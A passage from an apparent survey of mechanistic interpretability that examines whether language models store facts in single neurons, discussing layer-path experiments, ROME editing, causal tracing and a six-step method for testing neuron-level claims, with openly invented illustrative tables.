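Liu and colleagues removed units scattered across the network. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, instead asked which layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They used 2,000 factual prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models should complete with "German".

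The first operation, called locking, copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all the higher layers, so that the name receives no further processing. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual, and attention can still carry information from the name to later positions. If the model still answers "German", the layers up to that point have done all the necessary processing of the name. In the paper's illustration, this happens at layer 9.

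Not all the layers below that point may be necessary, so Hochman and colleagues tried skipping some of them, using an operation called isolating. It requires a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough to get the name most of the way, they supplied these vectors at the position of the name:

| Layer | Input at the name |
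|---|---|
| Below 4 | vectors from the Bill Gates prompt |
| 4 | the initial embedding of "Angela Merkel" |
| 5 to 7 | vectors from the Bill Gates prompt |
| 8 | the output of layer 4 |

Any information that attention picks up from the skipped layers is now about Gates. If the answer is still "German", those layers weren't needed to process Merkel's name. The search started from the embedding and jumped as far ahead as it could without losing the right answer. In the example, a jump to layer 5 produced "English", so the search went to layer 4 instead, and from there to layer 8. It continued until the name needed no more processing. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting list of layers a path.

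They then searched again without requiring the path to end as early as the first one had, which often revealed a second path. The averages below leave out the embedding, which Hochman and colleagues count as a step:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer that the name needs, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Layers on the first path, on average | 4.9 | 7.0 |
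| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Layers skipped on the first path, on average | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a second sufficient path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layers on the second path, on average | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Last layer on the second path, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |

A typical name therefore passes through several necessary layers. The evidence that these layers are not contiguous is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, where two thirds of the first paths skip no layers. In about a third of cases in each model, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other. The search tried only a few of the possible combinations of layers, so it probably missed some paths. However, Hochman and colleagues caution that a model may never use the second path in an ordinary run, and that this path could be left over from training.

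These experiments test whole layers, each with an attention block and thousands of MLP neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about single neurons. Suppose one neuron in layer 4 holds the link between Merkel and German, the layers before it combine "Angela" with "Merkel", and the layers after it put the answer in a form that attention can use. All the layers would be necessary, but the fact would still be in one neuron. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path may only transform the name's vector without retrieving anything. Their conclusion that the model stores facts across several layers goes further than the path lengths justify.

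The second paths are stronger evidence against the idea that one neuron stores the fact. If only one neuron at the name linked Merkel to German, every path would have to include that neuron's layer, so two paths with no layer in common would rule this out. The second paths tend to use deeper layers, but Hochman and colleagues required only that the two paths differ, so some pairs may share the layer that would contain such a neuron.

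In some cases, neurons at positions after the name may also help recall the fact. About 15% of the paths failed unless those positions could read correct information about the name at layer 0, before the model had done much with it.

### Editing a pattern across the whole layer

Researchers can also investigate storage by writing a new fact into the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Niu and colleagues later tested. People sometimes take ROME's success as evidence that facts have a precise location.

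They first used causal tracing to look for a promising place to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then ran it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run with one vector restored to its value from the original run. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the outputs of MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

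To change a fact, ROME edits the output weights of one such block. Meng and colleagues also use the words "key" and "value", but not for the weights of a single neuron. ROME's key is the list of activations of all the neurons in the block at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random beginnings of the text. Its value is an output for the whole block, which the method adjusts until the model answers "Paris" instead of "Seattle". If d is the direction in which the block's output has to change, the edit replaces each neuron's value vector vᵢ with

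vᵢ + cᵢd

where the number cᵢ depends on the key. "Rank-one" means that all the value vectors change along the same direction d. It doesn't mean that only one neuron changes.

An invented block with three neurons shows how the edit works. To keep it simple, each cᵢ is the neuron's activation on "Space Needle" divided by the sum of the squared activations, which is 5:

| Neuron | Activation on "Space Needle" | cᵢ | Amount of d added for "Space Needle" | Activation on "Big Ben" | Amount of d added for "Big Ben" |
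|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 | | 0.2 |

The output for the Space Needle changes by exactly the required amount, and the output for Big Ben changes much less because Big Ben activates the neurons in a different pattern. The real method also corrects for activation patterns that are common in ordinary text. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each block, so the new fact depends on a pattern over thousands of neurons. Meng and colleagues note that this differs from Geva and colleagues' neuron-by-neuron view. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored in one neuron.

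ROME works much better than editing knowledge neurons, at least on the test that Meng and colleagues designed. They tried to give GPT-2 XL a false answer to each of 7,500 prompts, and counted how often the new answer became more likely than the old one:

| | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
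| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

This doesn't show that patterns over many neurons store facts better than a few neurons do, because ROME also searches for an output that produces the new answer, and the knowledge-neuron method doesn't. Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits often fail when a prompt reverses the fact, so the edits are also narrower than the scores suggest.

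A model may handle an edited fact differently from one it learned in training. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues removed connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time in a smaller GPT-2 to find which ones a type of fact depends on. These connections involved heads and MLP blocks in many layers. After an edit with ROME, however, the new information entered mainly at the edited layer, and attention heads then carried it to the last token.

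### Where tracing points and where editing works

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability they could recover by restoring MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME and measured how far the new answer's probability rose towards 100%.

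At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

These numbers overstate the result, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the successful layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. So ROME's success at almost every layer doesn't fully explain the weak relationship.

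Hase and colleagues think tracing is still useful for showing where information about a fact is present as the model runs, but that this is a different question from where changing the weights can alter the answer. The distinction also affects earlier studies, including the knowledge-neuron study, that used successful interventions as confirmation of where a fact is stored. To explain their results, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit to one layer could then override what the model has gathered in others.

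Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation based on their paths. The name's vector has to go through several transformations, and an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. They didn't test this by editing the layers on their paths. In the two models they studied, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 or 8 on average. If GPT-J is similar, their explanation can't easily account for ROME working as late as layer 25 of GPT-J's 28.

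Another of their experiments suggests how such late edits could work. After the model had finished processing Merkel's name, they replaced the name's vectors in all later layers with those for Gates, and the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. Attention evidently still has to read the name's vector after the name has been processed. An edit in a late layer could therefore change the answer by altering that vector before attention reads it, even if the fact came from a much earlier layer.

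## How can a claim about one neuron be tested?

Suppose a search finds a neuron that fires on "The capital of France is" and whose value ranks "Paris" above every other token. The ranking shows that the neuron's output favours "Paris", but we need more evidence to claim that the neuron also helps produce the answer, gives access to knowledge about France or stores the fact. The six steps below start with the tests that take the least work, and each could count against at least one of these claims.

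### Step 1: sample the whole range of activations

People usually start by reading the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran BERT on four collections of sentences and read the ten sentences from each with the highest activations for a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings have nothing in common. The paper calls this the interpretability illusion.

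Two annotators agreed that 20 of 25 lists of a neuron's top sentences had a pattern, compared with only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in BERT's vector space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is a special unit. This is probably because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. These "neurons" were entries in BERT's final vector for a sentence, so the exact numbers may not apply to MLP neurons.

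*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one next token may avoid the illusion, because they are more likely to have the same function in every context. That could apply to a neuron that promotes "Paris". But the paper leaves activations below the top of the range to future work, and these may account for most of a neuron's effect. If a neuron had an activation of 2 on 1,000 passages about the French capital and 0.75 on 200,000 other passages about France, the top examples would all concern the capital, but about 99% of the neuron's total activation would come from the other passages.

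To avoid this mistake, we can collect texts from several sources, sort them by the neuron's activation, and read some from every part of the range, including negative activations if the neuron is gated.

Language models can do some of this reading. Typically, one model describes what a neuron's top texts have in common, and another uses the description to predict the neuron's activations. A description that fits only a few examples should predict poorly. Choi and colleagues' 2024 system also describes positive and negative activations separately, and work from 2025 combines the texts that activate a unit with the tokens it promotes. But Ye and colleagues found that even neurons in a random network can score fairly well, and a description can miss what a neuron does on a particular kind of prompt, as with Arora and colleagues' neuron for sums ending in 7. *Investigating the Encoding of Words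 in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that explanations written by a second model make the process a black box again. It is safest to treat a description as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts.

If sampled activations show that the neuron fires just as strongly on text about French cheese, that is evidence against the claim that it stores this one fact. But sampling activations can't show that the neuron affects the answer.

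### Step 2: vary the country and the question separately

A neuron that fires on "The capital of France is" could be responding to France, to "capital of", to the combination, or to a "Paris" signal already in the residual stream. Changing one part of the prompt at a time helps to tell these apart. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives similar advice for experiments that copy activations from one prompt to another. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds components that depend on the landmark, while comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation finds components that depend on the language.

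The table shows four invented neurons. Each cell gives the neuron's activation at the last token, followed by the amount it adds to the logit of the right answer:

| Prompt (right answer) | Fact neuron | Capital neuron | France neuron | "Paris" output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is (Paris) | 2.0, +1.2 | 2.0, +1.2 | 2.0, +1.2 | 2.0, +1.2 |
| The capital of Germany is (Berlin) | 0.1, 0 | 2.1, +1.3 | 0.0, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
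| The currency of France is (euro) | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 2.1, +0.6 | 0.2, 0 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of (Paris) | 0.1, +0.1 | 0.2, +0.1 | 1.3, +0.8 | 2.3, +1.4 |
| La capitale de la France est (Paris) | 1.8, +1.1 | 1.9, +1.1 | 1.9, +1.1 | 2.0, +1.2 |

The four neurons behave identically on the first prompt, so someone who tested only that prompt could call any of them the neuron for the capital of France.

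The capital neuron helps with "Berlin" as much as with "Paris", so it can't be what links France to Paris. The France neuron helps with the currency as well as the capital, which fits the claim that it gives access to knowledge about France better than the claim that it stores one fact. It also fires on the Eiffel Tower prompt, because the tower is associated with France. The output neuron fires whenever "Paris" is a likely answer, and may only amplify that answer. The France neuron and the output neuron both fire on the Eiffel Tower prompt, but the currency prompt distinguishes them.

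Only the fact neuron shows the pattern we would expect from a neuron that stores the fact. But this doesn't prove that it stores the fact, because an earlier layer might already have combined "France" with "capital of" to produce the answer. In that case, the neuron would only be passing the answer on.

The French translation doesn't distinguish the four neurons, but it would expose a neuron that responds to the English wording. Paraphrases serve the same purpose.

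Five prompts are enough for an illustration, but a test needs many countries and relations. If the neuron also fires for Belgium, it may respond to French-speaking countries. The prompt "The largest city in France is" is particularly useful because it changes only the relation and keeps the same country and answer. A neuron that fires just as strongly on this prompt links France to Paris under more than one relation, like the neurons in Huang and colleagues' constructed table.

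A test of a neuron that acts at the name should record its activation at the last token of "France" or "Eiffel Tower". The neuron has no direct effect on the answer there, so its effect on the logits has to be measured by ablation. It also helps to put the relation after the name, as in "France has as its capital the city of". If the neuron fires as strongly at "France" in this sentence as it does when the relation comes first, its activation doesn't depend on the relation.

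### Step 3: measure the neuron's share of the lead

Adding 1.2 to the logit of "Paris" matters only relative to the logits of its competitors. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures the right answer's lead over one alternative and reports the fraction of that lead an intervention removes. A result of 1 means the lead is gone, and anything above 1 means the alternative has overtaken the right answer. If "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 6 and removing the neuron reduces that lead by 1.2, the result is 0.2, or 20% of the lead.

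The choice of alternative determines what this share measures. Suppose "Paris" leads both "Lyon" and "Berlin" by 6. The capital neuron raises "Berlin" as much as "Paris", so its share is about 20% against "Lyon" and zero against "Berlin". If the France neuron raises "Lyon" as much as "Paris", its share is zero against "Lyon" and about 20% against "Berlin". The fact neuron and the output neuron each have a share of 20% against both cities, so this test can't distinguish them.

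Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits more than other measures. But they warn that general damage to the model from an intervention can look like a specific effect on that difference, so it helps to check each logit separately.

Rounding can hide or exaggerate small effects. Models often run in a number format called bfloat16, which stores logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. A neuron that adds 0.05 to such a logit may appear to add nothing or 0.125. Ties between two logits are also common in this format, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* doesn't count them as changes of answer.

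A substantial share supports the claim that the neuron helps produce the answer on this prompt. If the neuron is in the last layer, a share near zero against every plausible alternative refutes the claim. A neuron in an earlier layer could still affect the answer through later layers, and only an intervention can reveal that.

### Step 4: replace the activation with an average

Setting a neuron to zero can be a misleading test of what it does, because zero may be an unusual value for that neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on all text. It carries no information about France, yet setting it to zero could badly damage the answer. Replacing its activation with its average would change almost nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, where zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while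 mean ablation removes only the variation.

In practice, the choice between zeros and averages often matters little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units most important for grammar in several models. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, including a Llama model, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The study used one average for all units, though, so it didn't test giving each neuron its own average. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced activations with those from a slightly altered problem in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and got similar results with zeros and averages.

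Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can be more disruptive than setting it to zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that averages gave more variable results than zeros in models that score other models' answers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that averages did more damage in image networks. It therefore makes sense to report results from both methods.

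The choice of which texts to average over matters more. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference texts. The capital neuron has an activation of about 2 on all questions about capitals, so replacing its activation with the average over those questions would leave its contribution to "Paris" unchanged. The average over general text is close to zero, so using it would reduce that contribution by almost 1.2. The fact neuron is inactive on most questions about capitals, so either average would reduce its contribution by more than 1. Comparing the effects of the two averages therefore helps show whether a neuron carries information about France or only about capitals.

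An average may also be a value that the neuron never takes. If its activation is 0 on half of the texts and 4 on the other half, the average is 2. Resampling avoids this by using the neuron's activations on other prompts, one at a time, and averaging the effects. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is quite different from using the average activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to copy the activation from a chosen prompt. Copying it from "The capital of Germany is" changes the country but keeps the relation the same.

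Whatever the replacement value, a drop in the "Paris" logit needs a baseline. Random neurons are the minimum, but a weak baseline, as in the study of knowledge neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, added a stricter one by using neurons that matter for other tasks. They found important neurons for six tasks, such as addition and science questions, and set them to zero. On average, a task's accuracy fell by 27 to 29 percentage points more when they removed its own neurons than when they removed another task's. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. If removing a whole block made the model lose "Paris", that would therefore be little evidence that the block is specific to capitals.

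Attribution can't replace this test. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model had to work out who receives something in a sentence. Removing the neurons with high attribution scores didn't change its accuracy at all.

It also helps to compare the candidate with neurons that have the same attribution score. Removing one of them should weaken the model's answer to the original prompt about as much as removing the candidate does. But if the candidate stores the fact, removing it should not change the model's answers about the capital of Germany or the currency of France, whereas removing a general-purpose neuron probably would.

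*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a very specific effect in a model trained on a number puzzle. On boards with two valid next moves, the researchers replaced the activations of the neurons for one move with averages. The logit of that move fell by 11.4 on average, while the logit of the other move rose by 0.66.

If removing the neuron damages many answers about France, the neuron probably gives access to knowledge about the country. If the model gets only the capital wrong, however the question is phrased, the neuron may store the fact. If "Paris" keeps most of its lead, the neuron isn't the only place where the fact is stored. Later layers may have compensated for some of the loss, so the drop in that lead should be compared with the neuron's direct effect from step 3.

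### Step 5: switch the neuron on in another prompt

Ablation can miss a neuron that has a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where either of two components is enough to produce an answer. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works, but switching one on in a prompt where neither is active produces the answer. If both components are necessary, removing either one destroys the answer, and switching on only one doesn't restore it.

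The test's result depends on the size of the injected activation. Suppose "Berlin" leads "Paris" by 6 on "The capital of Germany is". Setting the fact neuron to its natural activation of 2 adds 1.2 to "Paris", so "Berlin" still leads by 4.8. Any activation above 10 would make the model answer "Paris". But this is true of any neuron whose value promotes "Paris" as strongly, so the result would show only that the neuron's output favours the token. Researchers should therefore fix the injected activations in advance and keep them within the range recorded in step 1. Yona and colleagues instead chose scales of up to 200 separately for each entity.

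Even natural activations can combine in unnatural ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first neuron's activation from the natural state (1, 0) into the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.4 from its centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it could also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and the model might then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

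Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often this happens. They added hidden pathways to four models and designed them to stay inactive on every test prompt. At the point of intervention, interventions that succeeded through these pathways often looked no more unusual than ones that worked normally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one type of intervention that was trained to change the answer. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, not single neurons, and their method was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

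Injection is the best way to test whether a neuron gives access to knowledge about France. Following Yona and colleagues, we could replace the country's name with "X", switch on the neuron at "X", and ask about the capital, the currency and the language. If the neuron does give access to this knowledge, the model should answer "Paris", "euro" and "French". If the model answers "Paris" every time, the neuron only promotes that word. As a control, we could switch on an equivalent neuron for another country, such as Japan, at its own natural activation. If that neuron also produces "Paris", the answer doesn't depend on information about France.

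The same experiment is much weaker evidence that a neuron stores a fact, because setting the activation by hand bypasses the neuron's key. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a prompt with other words is enough to produce "Prize", even though the model normally needs the attention head as well.

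### Step 6: repeat the search and count the candidates

A neuron may pass these tests partly because researchers searched so many. If an unrelated neuron had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the first screening, about 46 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons would pass by luck. If each of those had a 1% chance of passing again on new prompts, fewer than one would remain on average. Researchers should therefore select neurons with some phrasings and test them with others. They should also report how many neurons they searched, how many passed each stage and what counted as a pass.

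New prompts are a demanding test of a claim about one neuron. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 examples per task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were selected for at least half of the task's examples, so much of what looks important on one prompt may not matter on the next. The attribution method also matters. When they used two methods to find each task's recurring neurons, only 16% of the neurons found by either method were found by both, so a candidate is more convincing if both methods find it.

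Researchers should then repeat the procedure for other facts, such as the capitals of Spain, Japan and Peru. If most capitals have a neuron that passes, the model probably has a general way of storing or retrieving them. If only France does, the claim about France may still be true, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles capitals in general.

Results can also differ between models, even within the same family. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons associated with the person or thing that performs an action in a sentence. Performance fell by 9.4% in the smallest GPT-2 but by only 0.8% in the next larger one, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Researchers have to repeat the whole search in each new model, not just test the neuron with the same number. A claim about a neuron in Qwen can still be true if the search finds nothing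 in Llama, but that result is evidence against the claim that language models in general store the capital of France in a single neuron.
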